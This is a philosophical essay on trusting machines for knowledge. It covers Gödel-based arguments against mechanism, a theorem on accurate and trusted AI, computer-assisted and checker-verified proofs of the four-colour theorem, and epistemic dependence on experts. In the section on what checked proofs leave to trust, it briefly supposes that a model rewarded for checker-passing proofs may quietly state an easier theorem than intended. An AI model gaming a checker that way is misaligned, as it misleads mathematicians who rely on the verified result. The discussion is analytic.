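Chalmers thought step 2 was the weakest, and tried to show that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without the rest of the argument. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a similar worry, which he illustrates with the Knower Paradox. An everyday version uses the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, and so nobody would know it. So nobody knows it, which means the sentence is true. But we have just proved it, so it seems that we do know it. If people fall into contradiction when they reason about what they know, step 2 is doubtful whether or not people are machines.

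The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Penrose's argument by citing a flawed proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and it stood until Percy Heawood refuted it in 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they find "unassailably" true. But a mathematician who accepted Kempe's proof in 1885 would presumably have found it unassailable.

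Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, reports that he and most experts think Penrose was wrong about Gödel and AI. He also observes that current language models discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people can, although nobody built self-reference into them. This doesn't refute Lucas, since a model that prints G with a persuasive argument hasn't proved G in a consistent system, but Lucas also offered only a persuasive argument.

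Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's best-known contribution is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, yet nobody would conclude that Lucas is a different kind of thing from everyone else. A defender of Lucas can answer that the Gödel sentence G is a plain statement about numbers, while Whiteley's sentence depends on what "assert" means. Even so, Whiteley's example is a good reason to suspect that Lucas's advantage over the machine comes from standing outside it.

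Koellner notes in *Mechanism, I* that Gödel himself did not argue that his theorems rule out a mechanical mind. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable.

### A program that does the opposite

Lucas needed to know that the machine was consistent. Someone who trusts a machine simply assumes something of the kind, and Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, asked what follows from the assumption. They published a revised version as *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026). In its terms:

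- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A group of people **trust** a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system is **human-level** if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

They proved that a system that is both accurate and trusted can't be human-level. By "trust" they mean only the assumption that the system is accurate. This is much less than most philosophers mean by the word, but it is all the theorem requires.

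The main proof is about whether a computer program will finish (programmers say "halt") or run for ever. In the simple version, the system, A, always gives an answer eventually and gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question. Now consider a program that we can call Contrary:

1. Send A the text of Contrary and ask whether Contrary will finish.
2. If A answers "yes", go round in a loop for ever.
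3. If A answers anything else, stop.

There is nothing magical about a program that refers to its own text, and programmers have standard ways of writing one. A has three possible answers:

| A's answer | What Contrary does | Was the answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it finishes" | loops for ever | no |
| "No, it doesn't finish" | stops | no |
| "Don't know" | stops | A made no claim |

If A is accurate, it must answer "don't know" when asked whether Contrary finishes. But a person who assumes that A is accurate can work out the answer. A won't answer "yes", because that answer would be false, and Contrary loops only if A answers "yes", so Contrary finishes.

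This version makes trust look less important than it is. Anyone can ask A, see the answer "don't know" and work out that Contrary stops, without assuming that A is accurate about anything. The full proof fixes this and also covers systems that answer partly at random or sometimes never answer.

The program in the full proof takes as inputs any program P and a step-by-step record of A's computation on whether P finishes on every input. It checks the record and, if the record is genuine and ends in "yes", runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise it stops.

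If A is accurate, the longer program always finishes. It could run for ever only if P did, and it runs P only when A has output "yes", meaning that P always finishes. But A can't output "yes" for the longer program itself. If it did, someone could give the longer program its own text and the record of that "yes". If the program then finished, its output would have to be the word "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible. So the program would run for ever, and A's "yes" would be false.

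Here nobody can settle the matter by trying every input, because there are infinitely many. A single false "yes" from A, about a P that runs forever on the relevant pair of inputs, would make the longer program run forever too, so the person's conclusion now depends on A's accuracy.

The same construction works for other properties of programs. A program can be written to delete the user's files only if A certifies the program as harmless. If A is accurate, it can't certify the program, so the program never deletes anything, and anyone who trusts A can tell that the program is harmless. (This version assumes that A always finishes and does no harm itself.) Panigrahy and Sharan also cover planning and the problem of whether one point in a network can be reached from another. If A has slightly too little time to work through a large network of a given size, they can build one of that size on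 which A must abstain, although a proof of a few lines shows that there is no route.

### Systems that are only roughly right

Nobody expects a chatbot to be right every time, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement, which they call calibration. A calibrated system may randomize its answers, but if it answers "halts" with some probability above zero, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability. The same goes for "does not halt". Trusting the system now means assuming that it is calibrated.

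The new version of Contrary asks A its question repeatedly until a statistical test indicates whether A answers "halts" more or less than half the time. Contrary then loops forever if the result is "more" and stops if it is "less". The test is wrong at most 1% of the time, though it may be inconclusive when A answers "halts" exactly half the time.

| How often A answers "halts" | Chance that the program halts |
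|---|---|
| more than half the time | at most 1% |
| exactly half the time | at most 10% |
| less than half the time, but sometimes | at least 99% |
| never | at least 99% |

In each of the first three rows, the two figures are more than 0.25 apart, so A is not calibrated. A calibrated system must therefore never answer "halts" about a program that is at least 99% likely to halt. The theorem as stated, that A always abstains, is slightly stronger than what the proof shows, because A could answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time and still be within the tolerance.

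This requirement is much stricter than the usual meaning of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and she can be badly wrong about any one of them. Panigrahy and Sharan require the system to be nearly right about every program. A system calibrated in the forecaster's sense could be wrong about Contrary with hardly any effect on its average.

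### What the person's proof is worth

If A is not accurate, the person who trusts it has proved nothing about the longer program. The reasoning shows only that if A is accurate, the program always finishes, and A could prove that conditional too. Lucas's argument has the same gap, but it matters less here. Lucas wanted to show what people are, so he needed people to know that the consistency claim is true. The theorem is about people who make an assumption, and it holds whether or not the assumption is justified.

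Panigrahy and Sharan let the assumption rest on a mathematical proof, on testing or on both. If it rests on testing, the conclusion about the program does too, and is not a priori. Calling the program "provably" correct is then a loose use of the word, and the claim that A falls short of human ability depends on that word.

Believing each of a machine's outputs is different from believing that all its outputs are true. Someone who only accepts A's answers one at a time learns nothing about the longer program, because A never gives an answer about it. But assuming that all of A's answers are true lets a person draw conclusions that A never outputs, including false ones if the assumption is wrong.

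Suppose a user has excellent evidence that A is right 99.9% of the time, which would make it an excellent system for most purposes. The longer program always finishes only if A never wrongly approves certain programs. Because A has infinitely many programs to judge, an error rate of one in a thousand means it would very probably approve a bad one somewhere. So the user has no proof that the longer program always finishes and should suspect that it doesn't. No chatbot is anywhere near accurate in the theorem's sense, as the prohibited doses that some of them approved show.

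The cases on which an accurate system must fail are also very unusual. Whether acetaminophen is safe with ibuprofen doesn't depend on what a chatbot says about it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they speculate that programs which consult an AI system about themselves may not be far-fetched once people use such systems for everything. I find this easiest to believe of software that an attacker writes to behave well or badly depending on a security checker's verdict.

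An accurate system needs to be able to abstain, and this matters well beyond Contrary. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) argues similarly, on different grounds, that an AI that reasons consistently and never answers wrongly must be able to say "I don't know", and that modern AI has no way to work out when to say it.

### Another machine, or another person

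A second machine, B, can reach the same conclusion as the person. If its programmers give it the premise that A is accurate, it can follow the same few steps and answer that Contrary finishes. This works because Contrary consults only A. But another program consults B, and B must abstain on that one. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about retraining A to handle Contrary. The retrained system has a new Contrary of its own, just as each of Lucas's improved machines had a new Gödel sentence.

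B could be the same language model with different standing instructions, since anything that may answer differently counts as a different system under the theorem. But the premise that A is accurate doesn't help A. If A acts on the premise and answers "yes", Contrary loops forever and the premise is false. A might write "Contrary will finish" in a log that Contrary doesn't read, and be right, but it can't give that as its answer.

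People face a similar limit. Suppose a pharmacist never says anything false, and a version of Contrary asks her on a screen whether it will stop. If she presses "yes", it loops forever, and if she presses "no", it stops. Both answers would be false, so she has to press "don't know". Her colleagues, who assume that she is never wrong, can tell in advance that the program will stop. She can tell them this too, as long as she doesn't give that answer by pressing a button. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and their definitions support this. Her colleagues can prove something that she can't correctly answer, so by the same standard the pharmacist is not a human-level reasoner.

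## Believing a proof no person has checked (from 1976)

A mathematical conclusion that depends on a machine's accuracy is no better supported than the belief that the machine is accurate. Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map. Alfred Kempe's earlier proof was shown to be flawed in 1890. Appel and Haken's proof is still accepted, but it includes computer calculations that no person could follow from beginning to end, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone knows the theorem by reasoning alone. In October 2026, the same question arose for hundreds of results when OpenAI published a batch of manuscripts written by one of its models.

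### What the computer checked

On a properly coloured map, countries that share a border have different colours, though countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour. To show that four colours are always enough, mathematicians suppose that some maps need a fifth and prove that the smallest such map can't exist. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces how this strategy developed.

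Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours has a country with only three neighbours. Without that country the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves a colour for the missing country. The original map then needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five, so it can't have a country with only three neighbours.

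A country with four neighbours takes more work. If the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow in that order, we can swap red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries that includes the red neighbour. This frees red unless the patch also includes the green neighbour. In that case, the patch separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, and swapping blue and yellow on one side of it frees a colour. Mathematicians call a cluster of countries reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the cluster, perhaps after swaps like these.

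Kempe showed that every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours. His proof failed for a country with five neighbours, because it needed two colour swaps at once and one can spoil the other. Appel and Haken followed a plan of the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch and used a long list of larger clusters of countries in place of the country with five neighbours. They then had to prove that every map they needed to consider contains at least one of these clusters, and that every cluster on the list is reducible.

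Appel and Haken did the final version of the first task by hand. They gave each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours, so a country with five got 1 and a country with seven got −1. By a formula of Leonhard Euler's, the charges on the whole map add up to 12. They then moved charge between countries according to 487 rules, and went through about 10,000 neighbourhoods to show that on a map with no cluster from the list, every country would end up at zero or below. Moving charge can't change the total from 12, so every map must contain a cluster from the list.

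The computer did the second task. A ring of countries surrounds each cluster, and the program had to show that every colouring of the ring extends inwards, directly or after swaps, or else that a modified version of the cluster deals with the colourings that don't. In 1913 the American mathematician George Birkhoff had settled a cluster with a ring of six by hand. It has 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend at once and the other 15 after swaps. But the number rises steeply with the size of the ring:

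| Countries in the ring | Essentially different colourings |
|---|---|
| 6 | 31 |
| 8 | 274 |
| 10 | 2,461 |
| 12 | 22,144 |
| 14 | 199,291 |

Appel and Haken needed rings of size up to 14. They estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder clusters would take a person about five years of 40-hour weeks.

Sources disagree about how many clusters there were. Wilson gives 1,936 for the preprint of July 1976 and 1,482 for the version published in 1977, after Appel and Haken had removed repeats and clusters that contained other clusters. They later reduced the list to 1,405. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) gives 1,478, and *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) gives 1,834. The philosophical argument does not depend on which of these numbers is used.

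In August 1976 Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto and received polite applause. Many in the audience disliked its use of a computer, and some seemed to hope for an error in the printouts. Appel recalled that an audience at Berkeley divided by age. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), people over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, and people under forty couldn't believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

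The younger people had a point, since Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month on those pages and found about 800 mistakes, though most were typing errors and all could be repaired. When Robertson and colleagues tried to check the proof in 1993, they worried more about the hand calculations than the computer's, and soon gave up. They instead spent a year making a simpler proof, with 633 clusters and 32 rules, and wrote the long case-by-case arguments in both halves so that a computer could check them.

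### Is running a program an experiment?

The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the theorem had changed mathematics. On the traditional view, a proof convinces people, can be put into a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Tymoczko thought that Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and formalisable but not surveyable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

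1. No person has gone through the whole proof of reducibility, and none could.
2. Mathematicians believe that part because a computer reported it.
3. The report is a good reason only if carefully written programs, run on working machines, reliably give true results.
4. That is a claim about physical equipment, and only experience can support it.
5. So mathematicians' knowledge of the theorem rests partly on experience and is not a priori.

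Tymoczko accepted the theorem. He thought people knew it in roughly the way physicists know the result of an experiment, and that anyone who accepts it is committed to "changing the sense of the underlying concept of 'proof'".

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician produces an argument too hard for me to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same is true if a computer produces it. Teller is right about what a proof is. But Tymoczko can restate his point as one about knowledge, since the machine may have produced a good proof even though people's reasons for thinking so are empirical.

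Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the theorem has an empirical basis but denied that this was new. They argued that calculation always has an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who adds up a hundred figures on paper believes the total partly because she thinks she is good at sums and was paying attention. If relying on a calculation requires a premise about whoever did it, mathematicians had been using such premises for centuries.

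This reply removes the novelty, but it has the serious drawback of making a great deal of ordinary mathematics empirical. There are two ways to avoid this. The first is to insist, with Tymoczko, that a person's own calculations differ from a computer's because she can survey them. But a person can't survey a long calculation all at once, and Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko used "survey" sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. The second is to deny that relying on something requires a premise about its reliability.

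Empirical knowledge can still be reliable. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only partly by reasoning, but he thought a computer's report of a proof could deserve more confidence than a person's.

### Burge on memory and machines

Tyler Burge, one of the main defenders of entitlement, took the second way in 1998. Duede and Davey set out his argument in detail and defend it in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

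*Content Preservation* (Burge 1993) begins with the role of memory in reasoning. A woman adding 36 and 59 writes 5, carries 1, and needs the 1 again a moment later. She simply adds it, without first arguing that there is probably a 1 to add because she seems to remember one and her memory is usually right. Descartes had noticed that when we reach the end of a long deduction, we no longer see the early links but only remember having examined them. Burge holds that such deductions still give a priori knowledge. On his account, memory keeps an earlier step available, along with whatever warrant that step had, and adds no evidence of its own.

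The extension to computers goes like this:

1. People who work through a long proof rely on memory, and what they learn is still a priori.
2. So they can rely on memory without a premise about how reliable it is. They are entitled to do so unless they have reason for doubt.
3. The same holds for other things that reasoning depends on, such as the eyesight a person uses to read a proof. In Burge's words, "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed".
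4. A program that carries out its users' own method, by steps they understand, is a resource of this kind.
5. So Appel and Haken were entitled a priori to accept what it printed, as long as they had no reason to think it had gone wrong.

A thermometer doesn't qualify, because a person who reads one is learning something about the world and not just reasoning. Duede and Davey say Appel and Haken's program does qualify, because at any moment the two men could in principle have said which case it was working on and what it was doing with it. They call such a program mathematically transparent. They mistakenly describe it as checking that 1,834 maps can be coloured with four colours. Colouring a dozen countries is easy, and the hard part was showing that every colouring of the surrounding countries could be completed. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, since Birkhoff had used much the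 same method by hand.

Step 4 is the doubtful one. People can't reason without memory, even to test whether memory is reliable, but they can reason without computers, and they test computers before trusting their results. If Appel and Haken had run an untried program on an untried machine, few mathematicians would have accepted the result. Duede and Davey answer that testing shows the device can do the reasoning, but that the tests don't become part of the grounds for the theorem. A good night's sleep may likewise be necessary for following a proof without being a reason to believe it. This is a fair answer to the question of what the theorem follows from. But if another team's program had indicated that one of the clusters was not reducible, anyone deciding which printout to believe would ask how well each team had tested its program.

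Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has been right every time so far, other people have good inductive grounds for believing the next announcement. But they don't have the a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had, because they don't understand how the genius gets from one step to the next. Duede and Davey go further and deny that people get mathematical knowledge from the genius at all. This seems too strict. If a thermometer's long record of correct readings lets a parent know a child's temperature, it is hard to see why a long record of correct theorems could never let anyone know a theorem.

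### Is a printout somebody's word?

Burge also compared testimony with memory. The "Acceptance Principle" in his 1993 paper is the non-reductionist view that people have a right to believe what they are told. He defended it by arguing that intelligible speech is a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources can, other things being equal, be relied on to present the truth.

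Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, illustrates the conclusion Burge drew. Sally knows a priori that 65,537 is a prime number and tells Rick, who believes her. On Burge's early view, Rick can then know it a priori too, although he has never checked the number for divisors. But if Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, she gains empirical knowledge, because Steve's knowledge depends on someone having looked at the animals.

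Critics found it incredible that Rick could know anything a priori by listening to Sally, since he has to hear her. Burge had replied that hearing merely passes along the content of testimony, as memory does with a proof. *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2007) contends that the analogy with memory should be dropped. By 2011 Burge had given up the claim for his own reasons, and he now holds that a hearer's warrant always depends partly on perceiving the words. He still thinks that hearers need no argument for a speaker's reliability.

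Burge's change of mind seems to apply to the computer case as well. Appel and Haken had to read the printout, and Burge in 1998 treated printouts as intelligible messages that present something as true. If perceiving Sally's words makes Rick's warrant partly empirical, perceiving the printout should do the same for Appel and Haken's. This leaves a position between Tymoczko's and Burge's original one. The users of a transparent program may not need a premise about its reliability, so Tymoczko's third step fails, but their knowledge of the theorem isn't wholly a priori.

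In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), Burge denies that the entitlement covers clocks, because a clock's output is not an assertion or any other expression of reason. People who believe clocks need some other warrant, such as experience with clocks. A chatbot is harder to classify because it produces intelligible sentences, which Burge argues are a sign of a rational source, but so does Searle's Chinese room. So a user who claims this entitlement to believe a chatbot has to take a position on whether it reasons.

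### An opaque prover and a transparent checker

Duede and Davey apply Burge's argument to neural networks. Suppose mathematicians train a network to tell whether maps have some property, and it classifies every test case correctly. They then run it on Appel and Haken's list, and it classifies every item as having the property. The mathematicians can't say what procedure the network follows, so they can't regard it as doing their own reasoning for them. The network is in the same position as the genius, and its output gives them strong inductive grounds but no a priori warrant.

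Mathematicians have long treated inductive evidence as less than proof. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that extensive calculations suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Paulson takes this to show that mathematics has not become empirical, even though people now have to accept some help from software. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026, with the help of AI.

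A network's opacity does not matter if people can check what it produces. In 2023 researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that search for cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. One program found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Nobody could say how the model had come up with the program, but mathematicians could check that no three of the points were in a line.

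Duede and Davey's second claim is that people who accept a theorem because its proof passed a proof checker know it a priori, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and no one understands how the network found it. People can run the checker if the network writes its proof in a formal language. The checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. It checks a use of modus ponens by comparing one piece of text with another, as a simple pattern-matching program does. A logician with enough time would check the proof the same way, so the checker is transparent even though the network is not.

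John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who had argued with Searle, had called for something similar for the four-colour theorem. He wrote in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that a more convincing proof needed more use of the computer. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes". Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, completed a proof of roughly this kind in 2005 with a checker called Coq.

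Gonthier explains how it works in *Formal Proof*. He wrote a program that tests whether a cluster is reducible, and proved in Coq that whenever the program returns "true", the cluster is reducible. The proof for each cluster is then only a couple of lines that apply this result and run the program, although the run may cover some 20 million cases for a ring of 14. Coq doesn't write those cases out, so a person still can't survey them. Unlike in 1976, though, the program comes with a proof that it does what its author intended.

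### What a checked proof leaves to trust

People who accept a theorem because a checker has verified it still rely on the checker's core, where a mistake could let a false proof through. Developers keep the core small so that specialists can read all of it, and Coq can store a finished proof so that a separate program can check it again. Gonthier, however, says that the validity of a checking program "can be ascertained empirically because it does run on many inputs", which sounds closer to Tymoczko's view than to Duede and Davey's. Most people who use a checker have never read its core. Transparency, as Duede and Davey define it, is transparency to somebody, so their argument directly covers only those who understand the program, and other users depend on those experts.

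The hardware can also fail, and so can the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions. Robertson and colleagues concede that they proved neither correct and that people have to take both on faith. They add that the same computer error is very unlikely to occur on every run, on different machines and with different compilers, compared with the chance that a person would make a mistake somewhere in as many cases. This is a good argument about hardware, but as Gonthier points out, it does not help with a programmer's mistake, which every run repeats.

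The hardest thing to delegate is deciding whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone defines "map" for the checker and mistakenly allows only maps with four countries or fewer. The four-colour theorem is then trivially true, and the checker will approve the proof. Gonthier faced a version of this problem in 2000. He had proved part of Robertson and colleagues' program correct, but then had to ask whether he had correctly specified what the program was supposed to do. He solved this by formalising the whole theorem. A reader now has to examine only the final statement and its definitions, not the 60,000 or so lines of the proof.

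The risk is greater when an AI model writes the statement as well as the proof. A model rewarded in training for proofs that pass a checker may learn to state something easier than the intended theorem, and the checker can't detect the substitution. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and check that the proof doesn't add extra axioms.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves nearly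 400 without it.

Suppose a mathematician wants to use two of these results in her own work but has no time to study either proof. One comes with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. She reads the formal statement, looks up the definitions, and runs Lean on her own computer. If Lean accepts the proof, she doesn't have to worry about a sign error in the argument, because Lean would have stopped at the first line that didn't follow. She doesn't need to know how the model found the proof, whether it reasoned, or how often it is wrong.

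The other result comes only with a written argument, so unless she studies it she has to rely on the model's record. Three withdrawals out of 722 is less than half of one per cent, but that counts only the mistakes found within a day. She would also want to know how OpenAI chose what to post. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), notes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The reported progress therefore covers fewer than one in ten of them, and the reliability of the published papers depends heavily on how well the model or the company recognised the failures. Even a good overall rate might not hold for problems like hers, and one wrong sign can invalidate an otherwise correct proof.

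She has better grounds for the result with the code, even if Tymoczko is right that both beliefs are partly empirical. People know why Lean's next verdict should be as good as its past ones, because Lean applies the same rules to every line of every proof. They have no comparable explanation for the model. This difference seems more important than whether to call the knowledge a priori, and it explains why a checker can make an unreliable prover useful. If a model gets nine proofs in ten wrong and Lean rejects all nine, the tenth is as well supported as it would be if the model never made mistakes.

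The written argument still has some value, because other mathematicians can read it and mathematicians have always accepted some results on the word of colleagues. Outside mathematics, a proof checker can settle very few questions, so people like the man with the sore back have to depend on records and experts.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration against the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that pursuing the proxy harms mathematics.

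Appel and Haken had heard similar complaints. The mathematician and writer Ian Stewart said their proof didn't explain why the theorem is true, and that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". One head of department refused to let the two men meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would work on a problem someone had already solved, and that a decent proof might never come. Fifty years after the announcement, there is still no proof that people can check without a computer.

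These complaints don't show that anyone's belief in the theorem is unjustified. A printer who wants to know how many inks to buy for a political atlas needs only the theorem, and a checker's result is an excellent reason to believe it. Hobbes would have said the printer believes the theorem but doesn't know it, but by his standard mathematicians also don't know most of what they take from one another's papers.

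Formal checking can also improve understanding. Gonthier found that spelling out every step led him to new and simpler mathematics, including a new way of saying what makes a map flat. He thought this might be the most promising thing about formal proof. But he gained that understanding by writing the proof. When a model writes the proof and Lean checks it, people may learn only that the theorem is true.

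Such a person mainly lacks the ability to extend the result to new cases. Someone who has followed Appel and Haken's argument knows that it starts from a total charge of 12, and can work out that the total would be 0 on a doughnut-shaped planet. The argument then fails at the first step, which suggests that four colours might not be enough there, and some maps on a doughnut do need seven. Someone who has only seen the checker accept the theorem for flat maps can't tell whether it also holds on a doughnut, and would have to use the machine again to find out.

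## Depending on experts, and machines in the expert's place (from 1985)

People believe most of what they learn from experts without knowing the evidence for it, much as someone may accept a theorem because a checker passed its proof. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) wrote that he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, and that relativity physics is correct, though he had no evidence for any of these. He suspected that he could never have the evidence for relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus. He asked whether such beliefs are irrational, and philosophers now ask the same about beliefs people take from machines.

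### Good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons

Suppose a cancer researcher has studied the trials of laetrile, a supposed remedy, and has good reasons to believe that it does not cure cancer. A patient hasn't studied the trials, but has good reasons to believe that the researcher has such reasons. Hardwig argues that the patient is then rational to believe that laetrile does not cure cancer, even if the patient could not carry out the research, judge its quality or understand it. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, since each member could check a smaller share of what it knew.

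B's reasons for trusting A concern A's training, job and reputation, and Hardwig denies that they are evidence for p. The case against laetrile gets no stronger when B finds out that A has examined it. Also, if B relies on A and A relies on somebody else, the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence, because if nobody ever ran a trial, everyone in the chain is repeating a rumour.

An obvious objection is that B should become more confident of p on learning that a good researcher accepts it, and many people would call anything with that effect evidence. Hardwig replies that when two experts disagree, only A's evidence counts against the other expert's, and B's good opinion of A adds nothing to it. He also thinks the word "evidence" matters little, because B's reasons depend on A's whatever we call them. He is right that B contributes nothing to the research. But B can use only A's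 opinion of the trials to decide what to believe, and for that purpose the opinion works just as evidence does.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they acknowledge as an expert, and that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson may raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. So the layperson may have to accept that the objection is bad even though it still seems good.

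He allows B to refuse to defer if there is reason to think A is biased, lying, covering for colleagues or has given in to pressure. When the experts disagree, B should usually suspend judgement. B can also ask other experts how good A is, but this only makes the chain longer.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the teams that analysed it measured 300,000 promising events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper was reached. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence or fully understanding them, or the group knows the result but none of its members does, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

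### Where the chain ends when A is a machine

The man with the sore back believed a chatbot's answer about acetaminophen. Pharmacologists had tested the drug, other people had written about the results, and a company had trained a network on their writing. So a chain runs from the man through the machine to people with evidence. He needs good reason to believe that this particular answer came from the pharmacologists' findings, and not from a plausible mixture of things people have written about painkillers.

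The chain is harder to follow when a machine produces something new. A program might detect cancer in a patient's scan by a pattern no radiologist knows about, when nobody had any reason to think she was ill. The program had the scan, but Hardwig's formula requires the expert, A, to have good reasons to believe p, and it is doubtful that the program believes anything. The engineers who tested it do have beliefs, and they know how often it is right, but by Hardwig's standard this is evidence about the program and not about the patient.

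A better answer is that the chain ends with the doctor who reads the output. A parent who reads a thermometer has evidence of a fever without relying on anyone's opinion about the child, though she may rely on others for her belief that thermometers work. If the program is an instrument too, its output gives the doctor evidence about the patient in the same way.

This answer raises a problem for Hardwig. The thermometer's reading is evidence because it varies with the child's temperature. A good researcher's opinion also varies with the facts, so it seems that it should count as evidence too. Hardwig could reply, as some philosophers of testimony have argued, that learning something from a person is different in kind from reading an instrument.

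### Vouching for what one says

Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. Suppose a man sees his neighbour leave her house with an umbrella and concludes that it is raining. He treats her behaviour as evidence of rain, as he might treat wet pavements. If she tells him that it is raining, she also gives him her assurance. She has chosen to answer for the truth of what she says, and if somebody challenges him he can refer them to her. Moran holds that this assurance is an essentially different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence. Whether it is a good reason still depends on circumstances such as whether she has looked outside.

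By this account, a chatbot's reply is probably not testimony. A chatbot can output the words "I assure you", but it has nothing to lose if they are false, and nobody can hold it responsible. The company that runs it could vouch for its answers, but companies usually warn users that the answers may be wrong.

Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, describes a gap in epistemic responsibility that arises when we rely on machines instead of people for information. If a colleague wrongly tells me that there is no traffic jam on the way home, I can blame him for being careless or dishonest. If Google Maps gives me the same wrong answer, I may be responsible for relying on it, but no one is responsible in the way my colleague was. Grindrod expects the gap to widen as people ask machines what they used to ask each other.

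The gap doesn't show that the belief was unreasonable. Google Maps may well be right about traffic more often than the colleague. If so, a driver who wants to get home would do better to consult it, though she would then have no one who owes her an explanation.

### The teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

Other philosophers think that vouching matters less than whether the words are reliable. Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, defends what Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* calls the "statement view". On the rival "belief view", a speaker's words merely carry her beliefs to the hearer. Robert Audi argued for a natural consequence of that view, that a speaker cannot give a hearer knowledge by telling him something she does not know herself.

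In Lackey's best-known counterexample, a teacher called Stella is a devout Christian who believes, on faith, that the theory of evolution is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks that a teacher should present what the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class of nine- and ten-year-olds that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. They now seem to know it, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

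Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, set out the replies. Paul Faulkner agrees that the children know, but points out that somebody earlier in the chain knew too, such as the biologists behind Stella's books. The children get their knowledge from people like these, and Stella only passes it on. This is close to Hardwig's requirement that the chain end with someone who has the evidence. Lackey thinks the children inherit nothing from the biologists and know because what Stella says is reliable.

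To decide between these views, Carter and Nickel invent a case in which nobody who passes on the claim believes it. Three excellent physicists share a religious faith that rules out the existence of a certain particle. One of them observes it and submits a paper. The journal sends the paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment and confirm the result. All three keep their faith. Stella then teaches the result to an advanced physics class. If her students come to know that the particle exists, they are the first in the chain to know it.

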